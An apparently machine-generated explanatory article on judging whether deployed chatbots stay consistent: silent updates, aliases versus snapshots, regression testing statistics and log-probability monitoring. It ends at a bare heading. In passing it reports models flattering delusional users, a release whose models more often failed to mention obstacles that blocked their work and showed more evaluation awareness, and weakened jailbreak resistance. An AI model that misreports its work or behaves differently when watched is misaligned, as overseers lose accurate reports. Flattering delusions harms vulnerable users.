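# Judging whether a deployed chatbot behaves consistently over time, and what an incident-free record proves

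## What an incident-free record claims

An incident-free record is a period of use in which a system's operator has found no serious failure. Organisations that run chatbots often turn to such a record when deciding whether to give a chatbot sensitive work, meaning work in which one bad answer or action can cause serious or irreversible harm. For example, after a chatbot has answered routine questions for six months without trouble, managers might consider letting it stop people's benefit payments or tell callers how much of a medicine to take.

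Six months without trouble are evidence of how a chatbot will behave over the next six, but the strength of that evidence depends on details that the phrase "without trouble" leaves out. The software may have changed. Perhaps nobody defined what would count as trouble, or looked for it. The chatbot may also have had too little use, or the wrong kind of use, for a rare failure to appear.

### The layers of a deployed system

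Users see one product with one name, but several components shape the chatbot's answers. Together, these components make up the deployed system. The main component is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, determine those predictions. The system also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words), safety filters that block some requests and answers, a router that chooses which model handles a request, tools such as a document search or a refund function, and the serving software that runs all of this on shared computers.

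*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by where they occur. At the model layer, a provider can train the weights further or store them at lower numerical precision so that they cost less to run. The system layer includes prompts, filters, document search, tools, routing and the amount of computing the model may use for each answer. At the surface layer, the provider's own chatbot can differ from its API, the interface through which other organisations' software calls the model. A provider can make any of these changes without changing the product's name. A silent update is a change that affects behaviour and is not publicly disclosed.

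Providers' own documents show that the software around a model can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 3 February the company changed its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster, with the same weights. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long a bias audit's results stay true, reports that Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service on 1 July with a new safety filter and the same weights.

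Routing matters especially to an organisation moving from routine to sensitive work. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that OpenAI's router shifts particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With such a router, the model that produced the record on routine questions may not be the one that will answer the sensitive ones.

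The same study found that ChatGPT-4o behaved differently through the API than in the ordinary chat window. In 20-turn conversations, a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The API version showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behaviour as the chat version, and the chat version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI offers that API version specifically for evaluating how the chat product behaves.

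Even the settings a customer chooses are part of the system. In the tests for *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost every request about two veterinary dilemmas when its reasoning was off or set to low effort. During the same days, it refused none of 480 requests when given a fixed allowance for reasoning.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that always refers to that version. An alias is a model name that stays the same while the provider changes the snapshot behind it. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that calls language models, gives gpt-4o as an example of an alias and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 as an example of a snapshot. A program that requests the alias can start behaving differently even though its code hasn't changed.

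Developers can change the model behind an alias often. OpenAI's log lists four releases or updates between 5 May and 6 August 2026 for chat-latest, an alias that points to a model in use in ChatGPT at the time. An operator who counted six months without an incident under that name would be combining the records of several models. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

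A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. A version number also doesn't guarantee that requests will go to that version. Google released gemini-3.7-flash in August 2026, and from 8 October it sent requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash.

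Whether an organisation can find out which snapshot it is using depends on the provider and on how the organisation accesses the model. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned identifiers through their APIs, but only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently refers to. Seven of the nine also run a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Staff who use a chatbot through the provider's website therefore cannot tell exactly which version their record covers.

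Using a fixed snapshot helps keep a chatbot's behaviour consistent, within limits. Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier stay constant, but warns that changes to the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Some differences matter a good deal to the person asking. Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse the veterinary questions between two rounds of data collection, under an identifier that Anthropic describes as fixed.

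### Random variation and drift

A chatbot can also answer the same question differently when nothing in the system has changed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) identifies sampling as the main source of this variation. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token using computer-generated random numbers. The model then predicts the next token from text that includes the one just drawn, so a small early difference can grow. If the chatbot has tools, the difference can lead to a different action. Given the same customer message, a support system may ask a question on one run, look up the account on another and recommend passing the case to a person on a third.

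Operators can turn sampling down by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should produce identical answers, but on shared servers they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, examines why. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is, and batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change which token scores highest. According to msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the company's researchers sent one large model 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different outputs, which all shared the same first 102 tokens.

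Behavioural drift is a lasting change, beyond random variation, in how a deployed system responds to the same kinds of request. One odd answer does not establish it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure. They may be right, but chance could also explain the failure, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

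They lacked a measure of how much an unchanged system disagrees with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gets this measure from a null test, which takes two independent samples from the same model, compares them exactly as one would compare an old version with a new one, and treats the difference as noise. The nearest earlier figures that Kaplan found come from a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Based on those figures, if 5% of answers changed after an update, the difference might be only noise.

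Facchini used a yardstick of this kind on a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1. The model decided how much to invest in a start-up whose description stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each round took 5,400 requests. In September 2025, founders with a degree from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received 0.47 standard deviations more money than others. A year later the gap was 0.37, and five weeks after that it was 0.38. A preference for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero over the year and was 0.07 in the repeat five weeks later. These two results thus changed much less over the five weeks than over the year, and a joint test of all nine effects in the study indicated a real change (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test alone, so the evidence is for a change in the overall pattern. It is also impossible to tell from the outputs whether OpenAI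 changed the way it served the model or put another model behind the identifier.

### Stability and safety

None of this shows whether a chatbot behaves well. A chatbot is stable if its behaviour stays the same and safe if that behaviour is acceptable, and it can be one without being the other.

Facchini's results also illustrate stable behaviour that an operator might not want. Founders from elite universities did better in all sixteen rounds of testing, across models from five providers. Facchini takes no position on whether this preference is unfair, but an investor who thinks it is would not be reassured to learn that a model shows it consistently. Similarly, a chatbot that gives the wrong legal deadline every time would pass any test of consistency.

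Change can also be an improvement. Kirgis and colleagues gave the alias gpt-5-chat-latest fourteen opening prompts in October 2025 and compared the results with those of an existing benchmark, which had used the same prompts and alias in August. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. This was drift, and it left users better off. Even in October, though, ChatGPT-5 flattered the user nearly once per turn in the ordinary chat window.

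If an organisation's chatbot has had six good months, stability would make that record a guide to how it will behave in future. Stability would not make up for a poor record. If the organisation improves the chatbot, it will have a better one but less direct evidence about how the new version behaves.

### What a clean record has to specify

A clean record means that no major incident came to light during a stated amount of use of a stated system. To be definite, it has to specify the system, the kind of use, the events that would have counted as incidents, and the amount of exposure. "Six months without trouble" leaves nearly all of this out. A usable statement might be: "This snapshot, with this system prompt, these filters and these tools, handled 40,000 conversations about parcel deliveries between January and June, and reviewers who looked for the events on this list found none."

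The description of the system should cover every layer the organisation controls and as much as it can learn about the rest, with dates. The dates matter even more where only an alias is available, because someone may later be able to match them to the provider's announcements.

A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours has no occasion to misjudge a suicidal user or pay the wrong person. Even a long record of such answers is therefore little evidence of how it would handle work where those failures are possible. A description of the record should include the kind of user, the length of conversations and the actions the chatbot could take.

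A major incident is an event serious enough to end a clean record, under a definition fixed in advance. Without such a definition, people who want to keep the record clean can decide after each mishap that it was minor. General impressions can't replace the definition, because people's standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people who rate chatbots raise their standards over time, so a model can seem to get worse while staying the same. To separate rising standards from real decline, the study compares models with fixed versions and excludes aliases.

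*Exposure* is the amount of use behind a record, counted in conversations or tasks as well as months. Suppose two services run the same chatbot for the same kind of work, and the chatbot has a fault that causes a major incident once in 50,000 conversations on average. After six months, a service with 1,000,000 conversations a month would have had around 120 incidents. A service with 1,000 a month would most likely have had none in its 6,000 conversations, and its operator could truthfully report six clean months even though its chatbot has the same fault.

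Conversations are a better unit than months, though still a rough one. In twenty-turn tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help most often around the fourth turn, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end. Thousands of two-turn exchanges would have shown neither pattern. When a chatbot carries out jobs with tools, completed tasks may be a more natural unit. Months are still useful in the record because they show how long the provider has had to change something and which seasonal requests could have come up.

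### The agency example

The rest of this discussion uses the example of a public agency whose chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a month. The chatbot has gone six months without a known major incident on routine enquiries, and the agency is considering it for sensitive work. The agency will accept at most one major incident per 100,000 conversations. This is a limit on the failure probability, the chance that one conversation leads to a major incident, and the limit does not depend on how busy the service is.

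## Repeating the same tests on successive versions

The agency can infer little about a new version of a model from six months without incidents on the previous one, unless the two behave alike. The most direct way to check is to send both versions the same requests and compare the answers. Software engineers call this regression testing, because it is meant to catch things that used to work and no longer do. A 2023 comparison of this kind drew wide attention to changes in ChatGPT, and the dispute over its results shows how easily such a test can mislead.

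### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both snapshots through its API, so the researchers could ask each the same questions. In one of four tasks, they asked whether a number was prime and told the model to reason step by step. The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 500 questions correctly, and the June version 2.4%. GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 821 characters to fewer than four, because the June version skipped the reasoning and gave only an answer, typically "No".

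All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of these as prime too, while the June version classified almost all as composite. A test containing only primes gives full marks to a model that always answers "prime" and none to one that always answers "composite", although neither can tell the two apart.

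Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). Providers create capabilities in the initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, and regularly adjust behaviour with cheaper further training. On this reading, GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but nobody had shown that it had lost a capability.

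In a revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers and expanded the four tasks to eight. GPT-4's accuracy on the number questions now fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This partly answers the objection. Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on a set that is half primes and half composites. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so its score reflects a habit of giving the same answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor had described. But the March version's 84% is far above what any fixed answer could score.

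The two teams probably saw the March version so differently because they tested it on different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, neither below 30. The March version could apparently recognise many easy composites but few hard ones.

The revision still doesn't show that an ability had disappeared. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's advantage came from following that instruction. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence of lost capability and that slightly different prompts would bring it out. As their original essay acknowledged, this is little help to an operator whose prompts are already in use.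 If the same prompt now produces worse answers, the service is worse until someone rewrites the prompt.

The other tasks in the revised study moved in both directions. For GPT-4, the results included:

| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training) | 78.0% | 31.0% |
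| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code that runs as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Code that runs after removal of extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two rows on code come from the same 50 programming problems. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made most of it fail when the researchers ran the raw output. With the marks removed, the June code was better than the March code. Whether the update did harm therefore depended on how an operator used the output. It would have broken a service that passes the output straight to another program, but improved one where staff copy the code by hand.

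On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's score fell by less than one point, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Random variation accounts for some of this, but probably not most. The noise figures that Kaplan cites, 2.8% and 7.0%, come from this study's opinion survey, on which 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. Much of the change was therefore real, but it barely showed in the overall scores because new mistakes and new correct answers largely cancelled out.

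### Comparisons since then

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured how gains and losses on individual questions cancel out in the overall score. He gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small open models, asking each model every question ten times. The overall score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Yet scores on about 21% of the questions in the Llama pair and 28% in the Qwen pair changed by more than his estimate of the noise. In the Qwen pair, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse. The score on law questions fell although the overall score rose, so a law firm that upgraded because of the overall score would have chosen the weaker model for its work.

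Cacioli used a single noise figure for all questions in a pair, which probably understates the noise on questions a model gets right about half the time. Most of the changes he counted were too large for this to matter much, and among the changed Qwen questions the median shift was nine answers in ten.

Studies of hosted models have also found large changes over short periods. One was the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues saw between August and October 2025. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports another, in a study of how an AI evaluator influences the preferences of agents that adapt to its judgements. With the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator, eight runs in May 2026 gave an average influence score of 1.176. Eight runs of the same protocol in June all gave exactly zero.

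The study attributes the collapse to a silent update, which it calls the only plausible explanation. Its statistical test shows conclusively that the two batches differ, but it cannot identify the cause. A small change in the format of the evaluator's answers might also have produced the eight identical zeros by stopping the test software from reading them. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that a question-answering program built on the March version of GPT-4 scored only 1.2%, partly because the program could not read correct answers in an unexpected format.

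Kaplan finds that none of the studies of deployed models he reviews, from Chen and colleagues to Kirgis and colleagues, reports the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, a large difference is still informative, but readers cannot tell what a small difference, or no difference, means.

### Running a regression test

An organisation can do better than most of these studies because it knows which requests it cares about. The agency would begin with a regression set, a fixed collection of test requests that it runs again after every change. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language models by cost and risk, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and fresh requests. The fixed set lets the agency compare versions over the years. Fresh requests are necessary because the public's questions change, and because staff who keep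 adjusting prompts until the chatbot passes the fixed set may end up with one that handles those requests and few others.

The dispute over prime numbers shows why the test set needs both claimants who qualify for a benefit and claimants who don't, including hard cases of both sorts. If every claimant qualifies, a chatbot that approves everyone will look perfect. Wording each request several ways is useful too, but the different wordings don't count as separate evidence. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and treated them as a single unit in his statistics, since a model that mishandles one wording will often mishandle the others.

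The agency should then run both versions in the same period, with the settings it uses in service. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's results varied by up to about three percentage points between servers. Changing the settings can have a much larger effect. He trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether it would decline options that served its own interests. When the model reasoned before answering, it was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. An agency that tests with reasoning on therefore can't rely on those results if it later switches reasoning off to save money.

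Each request also needs several runs. Cacioli compared his ten-run results for the Llama pair with the usual method, a single run at temperature zero. The single run missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, mostly because the chance of a right answer had shifted without changing whether the single-run answer was right. A quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. He estimates that three runs per question would have given good reliability on his test.

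A program can score whether an answer has the right format or the right amount of money, but judging whether advice is acceptable takes a person or another AI model with written rules. Kaplan's AI judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same replies again, and it contributed much less noise than the models under test, so more questions would have improved his precision more than a better judge. When the same judge scores both versions, its constant biases tend to cancel in the comparison. The comparison will still miss a change that affects only features of the replies that the judge fails to detect.

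With scores in hand, the agency can count flips, the requests whose outcome differs between the versions. Abbas and colleagues define the share of flips as

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

where x is a request drawn from the kind the service receives, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes under the old and new versions. In their framework an outcome is a type of response, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. In practice, D is the number of flips divided by the number of requests in the regression set. It can miss a great deal. If both versions answer a question about medicine, and only the new one gives the wrong dose, the outcome type is the same and D doesn't move. Abbas and colleagues therefore pair it with scoring for correctness.

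D also counts improvements, so the agency needs a separate count of bad flips, which go from acceptable to unacceptable. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these negative flips and express them as a share of the requests that the old version got right:

negative flip rate = Pr[new version wrong | old version right]

In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 named the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each updated version in the study failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the older version had solved.

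The count of bad flips will be too high if the agency fills its regression set with requests that the current version has answered well. Some of those good answers were lucky, and the same version would get a few of them wrong on a second try. Because every request starts out as a success, these chance differences would all look like bad flips. To avoid this, the agency should choose requests without regard to how the current version did on them, and run that version again alongside the new one.

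### A worked comparison

Suppose the agency's regression set has 2,000 requests, and that it has fixed a rule for combining several runs of each request into one verdict. The results are:

| | New version acceptable | New version unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version acceptable** | 1,772 | 28 | 1,800 |
| **Old version unacceptable** | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| **Total** | 1,784 | 216 | 2,000 |

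There are 28 bad flips and 12 good ones, so D is 40/2,000, or 2%, and the negative flip rate is 28/1,800, or about 1.6%. The share of acceptable answers has fallen from 90.0% to 89.2%.

A common test for such a difference treats the two percentages as if they came from unrelated sets of requests. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is then about 0.97 percentage points. The observed fall of 0.8 points is about 0.8 standard errors (z ≈ 0.8), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. Based on this test, the agency would see no reason for concern.

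That calculation ignores the fact that both versions answered the same requests. Much of the uncertainty in it comes from which requests happen to be in the set and how hard they are, and this affects both versions equally. McNemar's test removes it by looking only at the 40 requests whose outcome changed. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a good flip as a bad one, so the agency should expect about 20 of each, as in 40 tosses of a coin. With b bad flips and c good ones, the test statistic is

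χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (28 − 12)² / 40 = 6.4

A value this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The agency therefore has good evidence that the new version is worse on this set, even though the same data seemed to show nothing at first.

Someone should still read the 28 answers. They might all be clumsy explanations of opening hours, or one might tell a claimant to stop taking a medicine, and the test result would be the same. A test of 2,000 requests is also too small to show much about whether the chatbot meets the agency's limit of one major incident per 100,000 conversations. A chatbot that fails exactly that often would produce an average of 0.02 such incidents in a test of this size.

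### Showing that little has changed

Agencies will more often hope for the opposite result, that an update has changed nothing important. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the chatbot is stable, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. Suppose the agency had used only 100 requests and found two bad flips and one good one. McNemar's test would give χ² = 0.33, which is far from significant, but the data would still be compatible with a fall of almost four points.

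The smallest shift that Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 percentage points. When he trained a model on harmless medical advice, its refusal rate on those requests fell from 87% to 79%, a drop he could not distinguish from noise. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

An equivalence test requires the agency to show that the versions behave alike, rather than presuming they do until a difference is found. Before testing, the agency sets a margin, the largest change it will ignore. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the versions and accepts them as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the agency tests separately for a fall and a rise larger than the margin, each at the usual 5% level. A small test gives a wide interval,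 which will probably extend beyond the margin, so an agency that tests too little can no longer pass by default.

For the 2,000 requests, the standard error of the paired difference is about 0.32 points, a third of the unpaired figure. The 90% interval runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a fall of 0.3. If the agency had set a margin of one point in either direction, the new version would not qualify as equivalent. It would qualify with a margin of two points, even though McNemar's test shows a real decline. Both results can hold because the new version is probably worse, but probably by less than two points.

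The example also shows why the margin has to be chosen before the interval is known, since anyone who saw the interval first could pick a margin that gave either verdict. Kaplan reports the smallest margin that each of his comparisons would satisfy and leaves readers to judge whether it is small enough. In this example, that margin would be 1.3 points. He admits that he did not fix his own reference margin of five points before taking the measurements. An agency making a decision should be stricter and set its margin beforehand, which it can do by considering the consequences. If the test requests resemble the real traffic, one point means 200 more unacceptable answers in a month of 20,000 conversations. That may be tolerable for questions about opening hours but not for decisions to stop payments, so one margin for the whole service is unlikely to be enough.

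### What an overall score leaves out

OpenAI's November 2026 release of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol shows why results need to be reported separately for each kind of behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they were more likely to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

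An average over all the tests would barely show a decline in only a few of them. If the scores on two of twenty equally weighted tests each fell by ten points and the rest held steady, the average would fall by one point, and a small improvement on another test could cancel part or all of that drop. Yet those two tests could matter more to the agency than the other eighteen. If a chatbot cannot open a claimant's medical report and summarises the case without saying so, the official who reads the summary has no reason to look for the report.

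The same release also showed a decline in jailbreak resistance. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's commentary on the models' safety documentation, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after seeing these regressions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had described running regression tests with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Testing separately for a known weakness gives a developer a chance to find a decline and act on it. The documentation also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations, which makes similar scores on the remaining tests somewhat less reassuring.

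Researchers have run into the same problem with their own measures. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change after harmful training, although two of the seven had clearly changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that one component of Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias halved between rounds of testing while a related component stayed the same.

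### Gates that can block an update

A test protects users only if someone acts on a bad result. Chishti and colleagues propose that organisations write down in advance what the model must do, group their test requests by the risk they address, and set a threshold for each group. An update that misses any threshold, however well it scores in the other groups, does not go into service until someone has reviewed it. In their example of a company that uses a model to write software, code that works with a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured data must be in the correct format every time, and security checks must find no violations. If an update fails, the company can rewrite its prompts, change the workflow or fall back on another model, and then test again.

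Chishti and colleagues tested the idea in a small trial, with 25 prompts on Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Database and authentication code stayed stable across versions, but tasks that required structured data often failed. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for instance, failed tasks that involved processing lists. These results support separate thresholds but give little evidence about where to set them. The researchers chose theirs by intuition and list calibrating them as an open problem.

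Random variation complicates the choice of threshold. Suppose a new version handles 96% of requests correctly in the long run, and the gate requires a score above 95% on a test of 200 requests. The version will fail by chance more than a quarter of the time. Requiring a perfect score has the opposite problem when tests are few, because a version with a serious fault can pass. A chatbot that makes a forbidden error once in 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of getting through 100 requests without one. The agency could reduce both problems by testing more requests and applying thresholds to the confidence interval instead of the raw score.

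A gate can also accept an update for some requests and reject it for others. Sheng and Lu tested whether an operator could predict which requests a new version would get wrong and send those to the old one. Some signals helped, such as the new model's confidence or how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. Most of them also require access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models do not give. Any operator can use the simpler method of dividing requests by subject. The agency could let the new version answer questions about opening hours while the old one handles benefit claims, for as long as the provider keeps the old snapshot available.

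The agency's own changes need to go through the gate as well. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends running the tests after every change of model, prompt or code, and continuously between releases to catch silent updates. The gate cannot block silent updates, because the new behaviour is already in service by the time the regression set shows a decline. The most the agency can do is notice quickly and switch to something else.

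## Detecting unannounced changes in a live service

The agency could notice a silent update quickly by running its whole regression set every few hours, but this would become expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day on a short benchmark, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Much cheaper tests now exist, but they show only that a service's answers have changed, not whether they have become worse, so they work best as a trigger for running the regression set.

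### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking, which uses the probabilities from which a model draws its next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities along with the answer, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A token with a probability of 50% has a log-probability of about −0.7, and one with 5% has about −3.0. The answer shows only which token the model picked. If a token's probability fell from 60% to 50%, someone reading answers would need hundreds of them to be sure, but the log-probabilities would show the fall almost at once.

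The monitor sends the model a single letter, "x", asks for one token of output and records the log-probabilities that come back. It repeats this, for example once an hour, until it has N lists from an earlier period and N from a later one. A token may appear in some lists and be missing from others. Where it is missing, the monitor gives it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher. It then averages each token's values within each period and calculates the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

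S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen in either period, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and the later period. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 in one week and −0.8, −1.2 and −2.8 in the next. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so S, their average, is about 0.27.

Whether 0.27 is a lot depends on how much the values move when nothing has changed. The log-probabilities describe the model's scores before the random draw, so sampling doesn't affect them. But the scores still vary between identical requests, because of the same batch-dependent rounding that makes answers differ at temperature zero and because successive requests may go to different processors. For two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuated around steady averages.

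A permutation test measures S against this noise. The monitor pools all 2N lists, deals them at random into two groups of N and calculates S again, and it repeats this B times. If the service has not changed, it makes no difference which lists came from which period, so the real S should look like one of the shuffled values. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a value at least as large:

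p = (number of shuffles with S_shuffled ≥ S) / B

If 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.27, p is 0.004, and the agency has good evidence of a change. The noise can have any shape, but the test requires it to be the same in both periods, so comparing a busy afternoon with a quiet night could mislead. Comparing whole days reduces that risk.

According to the researchers, the one-letter prompt "x" is enough to detect a change because most modifications, such as further training or storing the weights at lower precision, alter all of a model's weights and therefore affect its answer to almost any prompt. They tried sixteen prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than "x".

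### How small a change the method can detect

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each. They made some by training the model for between 1 and 512 more steps, with one example per step, and others by deleting a fraction of the weights or adding random noise to them. A good method should give a higher score when it compares a model with an altered version than when it compares the model with itself. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it does so for a randomly chosen comparison of each kind. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

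| Method | Requests | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, one token of output | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Short knowledge test | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so on average the new method may be no more accurate than the algebra test, but it is cheaper and better at detecting the smallest changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra test needed one in sixteen and model equality testing needed half. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights. A single LoRA step moved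 one model's weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step. The models in the benchmark are also much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so the figures may not fully carry over.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced a way to check whether an API serves the same model as a trusted reference copy. Their test collects answers from both and checks whether the two sets of text could come from the same source. With ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical distortion 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) covering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. A monitor that compares a service only with its own past would miss an endpoint that had served the wrong model since its first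 day, because the model would not have changed.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used their method to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared adjacent windows of 24 samples and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from 7 providers.

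Some endpoints were monitored for only part of the period. Monitoring totaled 42.8 endpoint-years, which gives 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have about a one-in-three chance of changing at least once in the six months of the agency's record. The rate varied widely by provider, however. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, and OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to be especially stable.

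The researchers had no way to check their detections. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The thresholds were strict enough that most of the 37 detections are probably real, but the researchers could not establish what changed in any of them.

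The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 was one of the endpoints without a detected change, but the monitoring ended in December 2025. Between May and June 2026, the snapshot's influence scores as an AI evaluator fell to zero. If someone had still been recording the model's log-probabilities in spring 2026, the evaluator study would have had some independent evidence on whether OpenAI changed the service or the test software failed.

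### Methods that need only the answers

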